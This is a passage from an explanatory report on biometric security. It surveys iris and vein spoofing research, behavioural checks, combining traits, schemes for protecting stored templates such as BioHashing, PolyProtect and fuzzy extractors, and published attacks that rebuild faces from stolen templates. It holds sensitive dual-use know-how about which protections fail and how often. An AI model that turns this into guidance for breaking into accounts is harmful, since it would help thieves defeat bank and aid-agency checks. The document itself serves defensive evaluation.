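A selfie shows the irises, but rarely at the size a scanner needs. Most iris scanners use near-infrared light, which brings out patterns in dark eyes that an ordinary photo doesn't show. Iris matching is precise enough to distinguish a person's left iris from their right and to tell identical twins apart, which face matching is known to do poorly.

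Generators can produce irises convincing enough for matching software. Mitcheff and Czajka (2026), in *When Humans Judge Irises*, trained one on real iris images and used a matcher to select pairs of synthetic pictures that counted as the same eye, and others that counted as different eyes. They then asked 163 people to judge 80 pairs, half of them real. The table shows how often people were right:

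| Pair | Real irises | Synthetic irises |
|---|---|---|
| Same eye | 75.0% | 57.6% |
| Different eyes | 77.7% | 73.9% |

The researchers chose only synthetic same-eye pairs that the matcher had accepted, but people recognised little more than half of them. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the pictures were real, so the study doesn't measure how well people spot fakes. It also doesn't show that a generator can copy a particular customer's iris, since the synthetic eyes didn't belong to real people.

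On this evidence, staff would be a poor backup for an iris scanner, because people misjudged about a quarter of the real pairs too. But they had seen only two worked examples beforehand. In an earlier study that Mitcheff and Czajka cite, novices who also knew details such as the person's sex and approximate age were right more than 90% of the time.

Synthetic irises have been a known threat since at least 2017, when *Synthetic Iris Presentation Attack using iDCGAN* concluded that they could be used in presentation attacks. The latest public test of defences is the 2025 iris competition, described in Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*. Dermalog won every part and was 99.99% accurate at detecting modern patterned contact lenses, which can hide or imitate an iris. The industry still had difficulty with two other tests, one using irises morphed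 by deep-learning models and the other using attacks that a payment company expects in practice, including paper printouts, e-readers and dolls' eyes. Only seven teams entered, and only Dermalog let the laboratory attack a complete system, so a buyer will find far fewer independent results for iris products than for face products.

### A hidden trait with a weak matcher

Finger veins are the trait least likely to be recorded by accident. To copy someone's veins, an impostor needs an infrared picture of the finger or a leaked record. Banks in Japan have used finger veins at cash machines, and the first commercial system dates from 1997.

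An attacker may not need a copy of the victim's finger veins. *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes synthetic vein images meant to match many people at once. A matcher with hand-written rules, based on a well-known published design, accepted the best of these images in up to 88.8% of comparisons. It accepted generated images that didn't look like veins in up to 94.2%. The same generator had almost no success against a matcher that used a large neural network, so the paper develops a different attack for neural matchers.

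The researchers fed the images in digitally, bypassing the scanner, and left out liveness detection and image quality checks. A quality check alone would probably have caught the images that didn't look like veins. The study shows that keeping a trait hidden doesn't help if the matcher accepts almost anything, but it doesn't show that anyone could rob a cash machine this way.

### Typing, gait and phone handling

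Behavioural checks look at how a person acts, including their typing rhythm, mouse movements, gait, how hard they press the screen and the angle at which they hold a phone. NIST counts these as biometrics, so its requirement for a physical device alongside any biometric applies to them too. Behavioural checks appeal because they can run throughout a session without asking the customer to do anything.

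Behavioural traits are not secret. Many websites and apps could record a customer's typing rhythm, and a security camera can record her walk. Typing checks also have no sensor that could tell a living hand from a machine, because the computer receives only key presses and their times.

*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) concerns devices that pose as a USB keyboard and enter commands. Citing earlier research, it reports that even simple imitation can substantially raise false acceptance, and that attackers who have the victim's own keystroke timing data are a greater threat. It also says researchers had not systematically tested whether defences trained on one kind of forged timing catch other kinds. Spoofed-speech detectors failed to catch kinds of forgery they had not been trained on.

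There is less evidence on imitated walking. GaitCrafter, listed in CVF's *Foundation and Generative Models in Biometrics* (2025), is an image-generation model designed to produce walking sequences that preserve a person's identity. If it works, it would be useful for training gait recognition, but that would not show that an impostor could pass a check, particularly one that reads a phone's motion sensors.

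Behavioural checks can fail even when nobody forges anything. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) examines software that uses typing rhythm to judge whether a person wrote a text. Someone who retypes AI-generated text produces a genuine human rhythm. Banks face a similar problem when a fraudster persuades a customer to make a payment, because the customer types and holds the phone as usual.

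### Combining traits

If no single trait is good enough, a system can require two. Suppose an impostor has a 7% chance of passing a face check and a 7% chance of passing a fingerprint check. If the two are independent, his chance of passing both is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. But requiring both also means rejecting more genuine customers. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of them, the two together reject about 5.9%.

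Combining two traits works only if the customer must pass both checks. If either is enough, the impostor's chance rises to 1 − 0.93², or 13.5%, because he can try both and needs to pass only one. Many products accept either trait for convenience. NIST's rules also allow a system to offer a different biometric after it has disabled the first for too many failures, which helps a customer with a cut finger but gives an impostor another check to try.

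The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A single peace-sign selfie may expose both a face and fingertips, and a video can expose a face, a voice and a walk. The more serious objection is that one phone or computer usually captures all the traits. An attacker who controls it may be able to replace every measurement, or the result of every check. Suppose that this is true of 1% of attacks, and that in the other 99% each trait gives the impostor an independent 7% chance (again, these figures are only for illustration):

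| Traits required | Impostor's overall chance |
|---|---|
| One | 7.9% |
| Two | 1.5% |
| Three | 1.03% |

Adding a second trait removes most of the risk, but a third makes little difference. Adding more traits after that cannot bring the total risk below 1%.

An attacker who can change whose face a computer expects doesn't need to imitate anyone. ThreatCluster's *German BSI Report Reveals Vulnerabilities in Windows Hello Biometric Security* (2026) describes a study for the BSI of Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system. The study, which focused on face recognition, found that attackers could modify the enrolment records on a Windows 10 system without Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security. Adding a fingerprint would help only if the computer protected the fingerprint record better than the face record.

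A second check therefore adds most when it runs on separate equipment. If an office has its own iris scanner at the door and employees also log in on their laptops, an attacker who controls a laptop still has to get past the scanner. The BSI's advice to combine biometrics with a PIN or password helps against a copied finger, but an attacker who controls the laptop can also capture a PIN typed into it.

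## Storing biometric templates so that they can be replaced

An intruder can copy enrolment records instead of changing them. Customers can't replace their faces after such a theft, so researchers have worked for more than 25 years on templates that a service can cancel and replace like passwords. These templates limit what a thief gains by breaking into the database.

Ordinary encryption isn't enough to protect stored templates, because a server usually has to decrypt a template before comparing it and so keeps the key at hand. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* that such encryption offers no security if an intruder copies everything the server stores, including the key.

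### Three requirements, and why hashing fails

The international standard for protecting templates is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), better known by its number, ISO/IEC 24745. It defines three properties:

- *Irreversibility*: nobody can use the protected template to learn anything about the original biometric data.
- *Unlinkability*: nobody can link two protected templates to each other or to the person they came from.
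- *Renewability*: a service can make many unlinkable templates from one person's trait, each of which recognises the person without revealing the original.

Unlinkability prevents a thief who steals one database from a bank and another from a clinic from finding the people who appear in both. The standard also defines *revocability*, the ability to stop an old template from working. The standard's definition of irreversibility is nearly impossible to meet literally, because any working template reveals at least whether a given face matches it. Researchers usually test a weaker requirement, that nobody can reconstruct a face or embedding that would pass a check.

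A website can protect passwords by storing only a *hash* of each one, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. At login, it hashes what the customer types and compares the result with the stored hash. *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (Juels and Wattenberg, 2013; first published in 1999) explains that this fails for biometrics because two readings of the same finger are rarely identical, and a hash function turns even a tiny difference in its input into a completely different output.

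Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers, and each has only a 1% chance of rounding differently at the next login. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 512 round the same way is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, so the system would reject the right customer more than 99 times in 100.

Designers have dealt with this in several ways, which differ mainly in what has to stay secret:

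| Method | What the service stores | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelable biometrics | A distorted template | In most designs, a key for each customer |
| Switching networks | An ordinary embedding from one of several networks | The embedding itself |
| Biometric cryptosystems | A hash and some correction data | Nothing that the service stores |
| Homomorphic encryption | An encrypted template | The decryption key |

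### Distorting the template on purpose

Ratha, Connell and Bolle proposed cancelable biometrics in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001). In this method, a service distorts a customer's biometric trait, stores the distorted version, and applies the same distortion at every login. If a thief steals the record, the service cancels it and enrols the customer again with a new distortion.

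The same three IBM researchers, Bolle, Connell and Ratha, describe several distortions in their patent *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions*. A system can warp a picture of a face, scramble the frequencies in a voice recording or move the minutiae of a fingerprint, either before or after it extracts the template. Before warping a face, it has to adjust the picture to a standard position and size, because the same warp would give a different result on a tilted head. IBM Research's *Performance evaluation of cancelable biometrics* (2010) recommends a different distortion for each account. It also lists compatibility with existing systems as an advantage, since a distorted fingerprint still has the format of a fingerprint.

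A distortion is irreversible if several originals produce the same result. Suppose a system records the position of each minutia on a scale from 0 to 100 but stores only its distance from 50. A thief who reads "30" can't tell whether the minutia was at 20 or 80. With 30 minutiae, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible originals. But the matcher can't distinguish 20 from 80 either, so a stranger whose minutiae lie on the opposite side of 50 looks more like the customer.

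*Cancelable Biometric Template Generation Using Random Feature Vector Transformations* (Ragendhu, Thomas and Emmanuel, 2025) describes loss of accuracy as the main drawback of many-to-one methods. The other common approach, *salting*, mixes the template with a secret key for each user. It can preserve accuracy, but a thief who has the key may be able to undo the mixing.

Ragendhu and colleagues propose a design that needs no secret. It cuts a list of image measurements into blocks of random length and replaces the numbers in each block with their median. It repeats this 15 to 30 times with different cuts and stores only the distances between the resulting lists. The worst equal error rates in their tests were 1.5% for faces and 1.7% for fingerprints. These rates are high compared with current face recognition, but the design started from older image measurements, so the distortion may not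 be the cause.

### BioHashing

BioHashing is a well-known form of salting. Jin, Goh and Ling combined a fingerprint with a random number stored on a token, such as a card, in *Biohashing* (2004). Teoh and Ngo applied the method to faces in *Cancellable biometerics featuring with tokenised random number* (2005). Software uses the random number to generate a set of vectors at right angles to one another. For each vector, it multiplies the template by the vector entry by entry, adds up the products, and stores a 1 if the sum is above a threshold or a 0 otherwise.

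Suppose a customer's enrolled template is (0.7, 0.1, −0.5, 0.5), and at her next login the camera gives (0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 0.6). Her key generates the four vectors below, and the threshold is 0. For the first vector, the enrolled template gives 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the first bit is 1.

| Vector from the first key | Enrolment | Login |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.8, so 1 | 1.0, so 1 |
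| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −0.4, so 0 | −0.6, so 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.8, so 1 | 0.6, so 1 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1.6, so 1 | 1.4, so 1 |

Both readings give the code 1011, even though all four numbers in the template changed. With longer codes, a few bits usually differ between readings, and the system accepts the login if few enough bits differ.

Now suppose someone steals the code. The bank gives the customer a new random number, which generates new vectors:

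| Vector from the second key | Enrolment | Login |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.6, so 0 | −0.2, so 0 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −1) | −1.8, so 0 | −1.8, so 0 |
| (−1, 1, −1, −1) | −0.6, so 0 | −0.4, so 0 |
| (−1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.2, so 1 | 0.2, so 1 |

Her new code, 0001, differs from her old code, 1011, in two of four places. Two random codes differ in half their places on average, so the old code matches the new one no better than a random guess would. The arithmetic takes almost no time, and the stored code is much smaller than an embedding.

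Early accuracy figures were remarkable. *An integrated dual factor authenticator based on the face data* (Teoh, Goh and Ngo, 2004) reported an equal error rate of zero. But such a figure is weak evidence that the system can tell faces apart. In the example, the same face gave two unrelated codes because the keys differed, so the system could tell customers apart by their tokens even if they all had the same face. An impostor using his own token would therefore be rejected whatever his face looked like. If he has stolen the customer's token, the system has to tell the two people apart by their faces, and the code does this less well than the embedding did because it keeps only one bit from each sum.

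A leaked key also weakens irreversibility. A thief who has only the code 1011 learns almost nothing about the template, because he doesn't know which vectors produced the code. If he also has the key, he knows which side of each threshold the template lies on. In the toy example, this narrows the template's possible directions to one sixteenth of all directions, and every further bit narrows them more. If a bank stores the codes and the random numbers on one server, a single break-in removes most of the protection.

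### PolyProtect

PolyProtect is a newer method for face embeddings, and its developers test it on the assumption that the thief has the key. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, study it for a system that would recognise recipients of humanitarian aid. The method takes five numbers *v* from the embedding and turns them into one number *p* of the protected template:

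*p* = *c*₁*v*₁^*e*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂^*e*₂ + *c*₃*v*₃^*e*₃ + *c*₄*v*₄^*e*₄ + *c*₅*v*₅^*e*₅

The key consists of the coefficients *c*, five different whole numbers between −50 and 50 other than 0, and the exponents *e*, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. Suppose the embedding begins (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3), the coefficients are (10, −20, 30, 5, −40) and the exponents are (2, 1, 3, 4, 5). Then

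*p* = 2.5 − 4 − 0.03 + 0.128 − 0.097 ≈ −1.50

To reissue the template, the service picks a new key. With coefficients (−15, 40, 8, −6, 25) and exponents (1, 3, 2, 5, 4), the same five numbers give −6.96. The high powers contribute little in both cases, and the method uses no exponent above five because higher powers could reduce small numbers to practically zero.

The service then moves along the embedding and repeats the calculation, either taking five new numbers each time or reusing up to four of the previous ones. The number reused, called the *overlap*, affects how much information survives. With no overlap, an embedding of 512 numbers becomes a template of 103. A thief who knows the key then has 103 equations for 512 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. With an overlap of four, the thief has 508 equations, and Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues advise against using that overlap.

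However, a close approximation of the solution would be enough for the thief to pass a face check. Some randomly chosen keys make such an approximation too easy to find. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues therefore test each key at enrolment by trying to reconstruct the embedding, and pick another key if they succeed. This takes extra computing, but only once per template.

PolyProtect's effect on accuracy depends on a detail that a buyer could easily overlook. The table shows how often a system based on the iResNet100 network wrongly rejected people at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. The test used phone pictures from SOTERIA, a dataset of 70 people. Without PolyProtect, the system's false rejection rate was 0.3%.

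| Overlap | Numbers in the template | Rejected, raw embeddings | Rejected, rescaled embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 49.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 128 | 40.9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 170 | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 255 | 16.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 508 | 7.9% | 0.3% |

The values in the network's raw embeddings run from about −4 to 4. The polynomial includes fifth powers, and the fifth power of 4 is 1,024, so it greatly magnified small differences between two pictures of the same person. Rescaling every embedding to a common range first fixed this. EdgeFace, a network whose embeddings have much smaller values, worked well without rescaling.

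The figures in the last column are slightly better than a real service would achieve. Each person in these tests had their own key, so templates from different people differed in their polynomials as well as their faces. At a real login, the service would apply the customer's polynomial to an impostor's face, leaving only the difference between the faces to tell them apart. The same problem arises when a thief uses a stolen BioHashing token.

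Unlinkability also makes it harder for aid agencies and banks to tell whether an applicant has already enrolled. If each enrolment has its own key, a person who enrols twice looks like two people. A later paper, *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026), tried using one key for everybody. It found three ways of choosing a shared key that made templates hard to invert, one of which tests the key on random numbers and needs no real faces. A shared key makes duplicate checks possible, but anyone who gets two databases that use it can link their records. To replace the key, the agency has to reissue every template.

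### Switching to another network

In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) propose revoking templates without distortion. They separately trained ten copies of a face recognition network with the same design, pictures and settings. The copies were equally accurate but produced incompatible embeddings. If a thief steals a customer's template, the service assigns the customer to another copy and makes a new template from a new picture.

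The researchers compared embeddings of the same person from different copies. For all 45 pairs of copies, even the highest score was below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. This held for both groups they tested, Black women and white women. Face recognition tends to identify women less accurately than men. The larger of two conventional designs averaged 97.49% accuracy on five standard tests, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points between copies. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, varied more between copies and suit the method less well.

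Each copy took 10 to 18 hours to train on four graphics cards. A service can train several in advance, so logins take no longer than before. It only has to record which copy each customer uses.

With this method, a stolen template won't work if submitted directly to the new network, but it is still an ordinary embedding. A thief who can reconstruct a face from it can submit that face to any network. Bhatta and colleagues consider this difficult without detailed knowledge of the original network, but Prabhakar and colleagues cite earlier work that casts doubt on this, in which reconstruction from unprotected embeddings succeeded more than 90% of the time. Bhatta and colleagues also didn't test whether someone could convert embeddings from one copy of the network into those of another. Switching networks therefore makes templates revocable, but it doesn't meet the standard's requirement that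 they be irreversible.

### Fuzzy commitment

Biometric cryptosystems are designed to restore the advantage of password hashing, where the service has no secret key to lose. Juels and Wattenberg's fuzzy commitment does this with an *error-correcting code*, which engineers developed for sending messages over noisy lines. A simple code sends each bit five times, so that 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. The receiver reads 01001 as 0 because most of its bits are 0, and this is correct unless noise changed more than two bits.

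A fuzzy commitment treats the difference between two readings of a finger as noise on such a line. Juels and Wattenberg give an example with a template of ten bits and four possible codewords, each made of two blocks of five equal bits. The service first enrols the customer:

1. The scanner reads her finger as 01010 10101.
2. The service picks a codeword at random, here 00000 11111.
3. It compares the two bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The result, 01010 01010, is the *offset*.
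4. It stores the offset and a hash of the codeword, and deletes the reading and the codeword.

When she logs in, the scanner reads 11010 11101, which differs from the first reading in two places. The service flips the bits marked by the offset and gets 10000 10111. Most bits in the first block are 0 and most in the second are 1, so the service corrects the result to 00000 11111. It then hashes the corrected result, finds that the hash matches the stored one, and lets her in. An exact comparison works because the correction removed the noise before hashing.

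The service can replace the record by picking another codeword, which gives a new offset and a new hash. The calculation is fast. With the hash function that Juels and Wattenberg used, the record is only about 20 bytes longer than the template.

This toy code protects nothing, because a thief can hash all four codewords and see which one matches the stored hash. A real code needs far more codewords, but packing more into the same length leaves less room between them for correcting errors. Juels and Wattenberg suggest a code with 511 bits and 2⁷⁶ codewords, which corrects up to 85 wrong bits, or almost 17%. If a customer's readings often differ by more than that, the system will often reject her, and the operator can't simply lower a threshold as with an ordinary matcher.

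The security proof also assumes that every possible template is equally likely, but real traits follow patterns. In the example, the offset leaves four possible fingerprints, one for each codeword. If three of them don't look like real fingerprints, the thief knows the fourth is hers. Many templates also aren't strings of bits, so engineers have to convert them first, which may reduce accuracy. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected biometric cryptosystems for aid distribution partly because of known accuracy problems.

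### Fuzzy vaults and fuzzy extractors

Fuzzy commitment compares bits in a fixed order, so it works poorly for fingerprints. A scanner may miss one minutia and find another, which shifts all the later entries in the list. *A Fuzzy Vault Scheme* (Juels and Sudan, 2013) avoids the need for an order by hiding a secret in a polynomial.

For example, the secret could be the numbers 2 and 3, which define the line *y* = 2*x* + 3. If the customer's minutiae have the values 1, 4, 6 and 8, the service stores the matching points on the line, (1, 5), (4, 11), (6, 15) and (8, 19). It mixes them with decoys that are off the line, such as (2, 12), (3, 4), (5, 8) and (7, 9). At login the scanner finds 1, 4 and 6 but misreads 8 as 5. Three of the four points the customer selects still lie on one line, which reveals the secret. A thief doesn't know which points to select, but could soon find the line if there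 were only four decoys. A real vault therefore uses a more complex polynomial and many more decoys, and takes up considerably more storage than a fuzzy commitment.

A *fuzzy extractor* turns a noisy reading into a random-looking key. At enrolment it produces the key and some *helper data*. At login, a similar reading combined with the helper data reproduces the same key. Prabhakar and colleagues assume that a thief gets everything on the server, including the helper data, as designers of password storage do. Most older extractors measure similarity by counting differing bits, whereas face systems usually measure the distance between lists of numbers called embeddings. They found only two earlier designs that work with such distances and have practical settings, and the helper data of both leaked information about the face. They propose a replacement, Snapper-FE, with a security proof that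 depends on how varied the embeddings are.

That variety limits every method that has no separate secret. A record that accepts any face close enough to the customer's also lets a thief test faces against it on his own computer, where nobody limits his attempts. If the FMR is 1 in 10,000, a collection of 10,000 unrelated faces has a 63% chance of containing at least one that fits. The 2⁷⁶ codewords don't help, because the thief is guessing faces rather than codewords. A service can make this much harder by adding a secret key kept on separate equipment, but it then has to protect a key again.

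### Comparing templates without decrypting them

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. The customer in the first section had the template (0.8, 0.6) and a login picture with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which gave a similarity of 0.96. The server receives both lists encrypted, then multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers to get an encrypted 0.96, without ever decrypting the template, the new embedding or the score.

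This solves the problem with ordinary encryption only if the server doesn't hold the decryption key. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the sensor that takes the picture has the key. An intruder who breaks into the server then finds only encrypted templates, but could decrypt them all if the server also held the key.

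In this arrangement, the server can't read the result it computes, so it relies on whoever decrypts the result to report it correctly. That may be acceptable for a terminal at an office door, which the employer controls. It is much less suitable for a remote customer's phone, because a fraudster who controls the phone could report a match that never happened.

The first encrypted systems returned the similarity score. An attacker who can submit embeddings of his choice can use each score to check whether he is getting closer to the customer's template. Newer systems therefore also compare the score with the threshold under encryption and return only yes or no. This reveals much less, because a score with three decimal places can take about 2,000 values, while a stranger almost always gets a no. Rahimi and colleagues found that enough yes-or-no answers can still reveal the template, so the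 service also has to limit attempts.

Encryption barely reduces accuracy, because the calculation is nearly the same as without it. Some systems have to round the numbers in the template first, which lowers accuracy slightly. The main drawback is computing time. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected the method for aid distribution because it needs too much computing and nobody can guarantee safe storage for the key in a crisis zone.

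Changing the encryption key replaces every stored record, which helps if a thief took only the encrypted templates. If the old key leaked too, the change comes too late because the thief already has the original embeddings. Ragendhu and colleagues note that some researchers combine methods to limit the damage from such a leak. If a service distorts the template before encrypting it, a thief with the decryption key gets only the distorted version.

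### Reissuing a template after a theft

Replacing a template usually requires a new sample from the customer, because a well-designed service has deleted the original. Bhatta and colleagues allow for archiving enrolment pictures where policy permits, which would spare the customer this step. But the archive would be a better target for a thief than the templates, because the thief wouldn't have to reconstruct the pictures.

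A convenient way to replace a leaked template is to wait for the customer's next login and make the new template from that picture. This is safe if the thief can't use the stolen data, but otherwise he may log in first, and the service will make the new template from the picture he submits. After a serious leak, a bank should cancel the old templates at once and verify each customer another way before enrolling them again.

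## What attacks on protected templates have shown

When a thief steals a bank's template database, the worst possibility is *template inversion*, in which the thief reconstructs a face from a stored template and uses that face to pass an identity check.

A face recognition network discards most of the picture when it creates an embedding, so nobody can decode the embedding like a compressed photograph. But an attacker can train another network on many pairs of faces and embeddings to generate a new picture whose embedding is close to the stolen one. Anyone who can run the recogniser can make these pairs from public photographs. The new picture may have the wrong hair or background and still pass, because the matcher compares only embeddings.

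### Faces rebuilt from unprotected templates

Many services store embeddings instead of photographs, partly because data protection rules require them to keep no more data than they need. This gives little protection against inversion. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) trained a system on 70,000 face pictures to invert embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 photographs, and on AgeDB, which shows 568 famous people at very different ages. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that matched a real photograph of the person at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. The other recogniser in the table, ElasticFace, was not used to train the system.

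| Real photograph | Checked by ArcFace | Checked by ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, the enrolled photo | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| LFW, another photo of the person | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| AgeDB, another photo of the person | 33.0% | 24.9% |

The rates for the enrolled photo matter most to the service that lost the template, since it compares every login with that photo. The rates for another photo better indicate whether the thief could get into a different service, where the customer enrolled with a different picture. On LFW, changing the recogniser made almost no difference.

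The AgeDB figures are much lower, partly because even real photographs of one person match less often when they are taken many years apart. The result also depends on which recogniser made the template. When Shen and colleagues inverted ElasticFace templates instead, 74% of the rebuilt LFW faces matched another photo.

These rates are all for matching alone, at a threshold ten times looser than NIST allows. The thief would still have to get the picture past liveness detection or inject it, which isn't always difficult. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent tests from 2023 and 2026 in which a printed photograph got past the face check on a large share of the smartphones on sale.

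In these tests, the thief could run the recogniser that made the stolen templates. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested an attack without that access. They trained a system to rebuild faces using templates from five recognisers, then tested it on templates from others. For six recognisers not used in training, 25% to 37% of the rebuilt faces matched the enrolled photo at a false match rate of 0.1%, and 15% to 17% matched another photo of the same person. With earlier inversion methods, about 0.1% matched the enrolled photo, which is no better than using a stranger's face.

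Keeping the recogniser private therefore still helps, but much less than it did. This weakens the case for revoking templates by moving customers to another copy of a network. An intruder who copies a server's templates may also find the network there.

### PolyProtect with random and selected keys

PolyProtect distorts an embedding with a polynomial whose numbers serve as the customer's key. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested it against a thief who knows the method and has everyone's key. Their attack was stronger than the one in the original evaluation. They counted a template as inverted if the attack recovered an embedding close enough to the original to pass a matcher for unprotected embeddings.

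The attack worked on most templates with randomly chosen keys, but on very few of those whose keys had passed the researchers' test at enrolment. The table compares random and selected keys for 337 people photographed in a studio-like setting, with the iResNet100 recogniser and a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, NIST's limit. The overlap is the number of embedding values that neighbouring calculations share.

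| Overlap | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Genuine users rejected, random keys | Genuine users rejected, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

With random keys, an operator has to choose between accuracy and protection. With selected keys, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues recommend an overlap of 3 because it gives the best accuracy and almost the same protection as smaller overlaps. At an overlap of 4, they couldn't find a working key for some people. At the looser FMR of 0.1%, across three collections and two recognisers, the attack inverted 68% to 100% of templates with random keys and 0% to 4.4% with selected keys, which at the upper end would be 44,000 people in a stolen database of a million.

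With selected keys, the system rejects more genuine users, especially when the pictures are difficult. On images from a near-infrared camera in a car, the rejection rate at an overlap of 3 rose from about 2% to between 10% and 14%, depending on the recogniser. Finding a good key also took an average of half an hour and more than 400 failed candidates per person. Running the searches one after another for a million customers would take about 58 years. A less strict test cut the search to 13 minutes but raised the share of inverted templates from 0.03% to 0.24%, which looks like a reasonable trade-off.

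The low inversion rates may understate the risk. The researchers selected keys that defeated one particular attack, then measured the rates using the same attack from new starting points. That attack did better than its predecessor, and a different one might do better still. The rates also average ten runs per template, so the share of people for whom at least one run succeeded could be higher.

Separate keys also hide duplicate enrolments. In the later paper that builds on these results, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues found that about 90% of comparisons between templates of the same person failed when each enrolment had its own key. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when everyone shared one key instead, always with an overlap of 3:

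| How the system-wide key was chosen | Inverted at an FMR of 0.1% | Inverted at an FMR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| From keys selected for individual people | 0.5% to 3.4% | 0% to 0.2% |
| By testing keys on random numbers | 0.1% to 1.1% | 0% |
| By assembling a key from parts of good keys | 2.1% to 10.1% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

One key can therefore replace the individual keys if the operator selects it. Testing keys on random numbers gave the best protection. A shared key avoids a half-hour key search for each new customer, but accuracy was slightly lower than with selected individual keys.

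The good keys gave little weight to the embedding value that the polynomial leaves unchanged and a lot of weight to the one it squares. Squaring removes the sign, so 0.3 and −0.3 give the same result, which probably explains why these keys are harder to reverse.

### Fuzzy extractors for face embeddings

A fuzzy extractor stores a hash and some helper data, and has no secret key for the service to lose. Prabhakar and colleagues tested how much the helper data reveals after a thief copies the whole database. Their main target was Facial-FE, an earlier scheme that corrects the differences between two pictures by moving each embedding to the nearest point of a regular grid, called a lattice. The tests used two lattices, E8 and Leech.

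The table gives results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The second column shows how many faces rebuilt by PIPE, the researchers' own attack, matched the original on the unprotected recogniser.

| Stored record | Rebuilt faces that matched | Genuine users rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected embedding | 100% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Facial-FE with the E8 lattice | 99.8% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
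| Facial-FE with the Leech lattice | 65.1% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Facial-FE, Leech, randomised | 66.5% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Snapper-FE | 0.4% | 16.5% | 4.0% |

Facial-FE fails because its helper data records how far the embedding lay from the nearest grid point, and an attacker can learn a good deal about whose face it was from that distance. In a test on ten enrolments, the helper data for the E8 version reduced the uncertainty about the hidden value from 3.62 bits to 0.024 bits. This means the chance of guessing the value correctly on the first try rose from roughly 8% to 98%. The starting uncertainty was so low because the test used a limited collection of faces.

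Three older inversion attacks had succeeded against the randomised version at most 5.5% of the time, so a vendor who had tested only those could have called it safe. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) reports another case where protection that resisted one attack failed against a later one, in DecoyFace, a face recognition system designed to protect privacy. An earlier type of attack on DecoyFace produced a face that didn't match the right person. With the new attack, Face++'s commercial face comparison service accepted 81.0% of the faces as the right person, and Amazon's accepted 74.9%.

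Snapper-FE, the replacement that Prabhakar and colleagues propose, stores only hashes of the grid points, not distances from them. It computes each hash from one block of the embedding and accepts a login if at least 4 of 21 blocks agree. None of the tested attacks did better than random guessing against it. Its security proof also covers attacks nobody has tried, but the researchers haven't measured whether real faces vary as much as the proof assumes.

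Snapper-FE is better at hiding what the customer looks like than at keeping strangers out of her account. It accepts 4% of strangers, 400 times NIST's limit. A thief who tested 25 unrelated faces against the stolen record would have a 64% chance of finding one that the service would accept, even though it wouldn't look like the customer. Taking several pictures at each login and going by the majority brought the rate below 2%, which is still far too high for a bank. Part of the problem is FaceNet, the recogniser in these tests, which wrongly accepted 0.6% of strangers even without protection.

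In the same paper, the researchers built another fuzzy extractor that used a new random lattice for each record. One stolen record revealed little, but two records made from the same picture let them recover the original embedding exactly, for all 1,000 pictures they tried. A service that archives enrolment pictures and reissues templates from them would create such pairs. Buyers of a revocable scheme should therefore ask whether anyone has tested it against a thief who holds both the old and new records.

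### What yes-or-no answers reveal

Homomorphic encryption avoids many of these problems, but Rahimi and colleagues at the University of Haifa reconstructed encrypted templates without breaking the encryption, using only the results "accepted" and "rejected". Each result depends on the hidden template, so enough results reveal it. The same applies to any protection that preserves the matcher's accuracy, since it has to produce the same results.

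The researchers tested 300 people from LFW and then turned the recovered templates into faces. They report that these faces passed more than 98% of the time, but this holds only for the enrolled photo on the same recogniser. At an FMR of 0.1%, the acceptance rates were:

| What the rebuilt face was compared with | ArcFace templates | FaceNet templates |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled photo, same recogniser | 99% | 100% |
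| Another photo, same recogniser | 77% | 95% |
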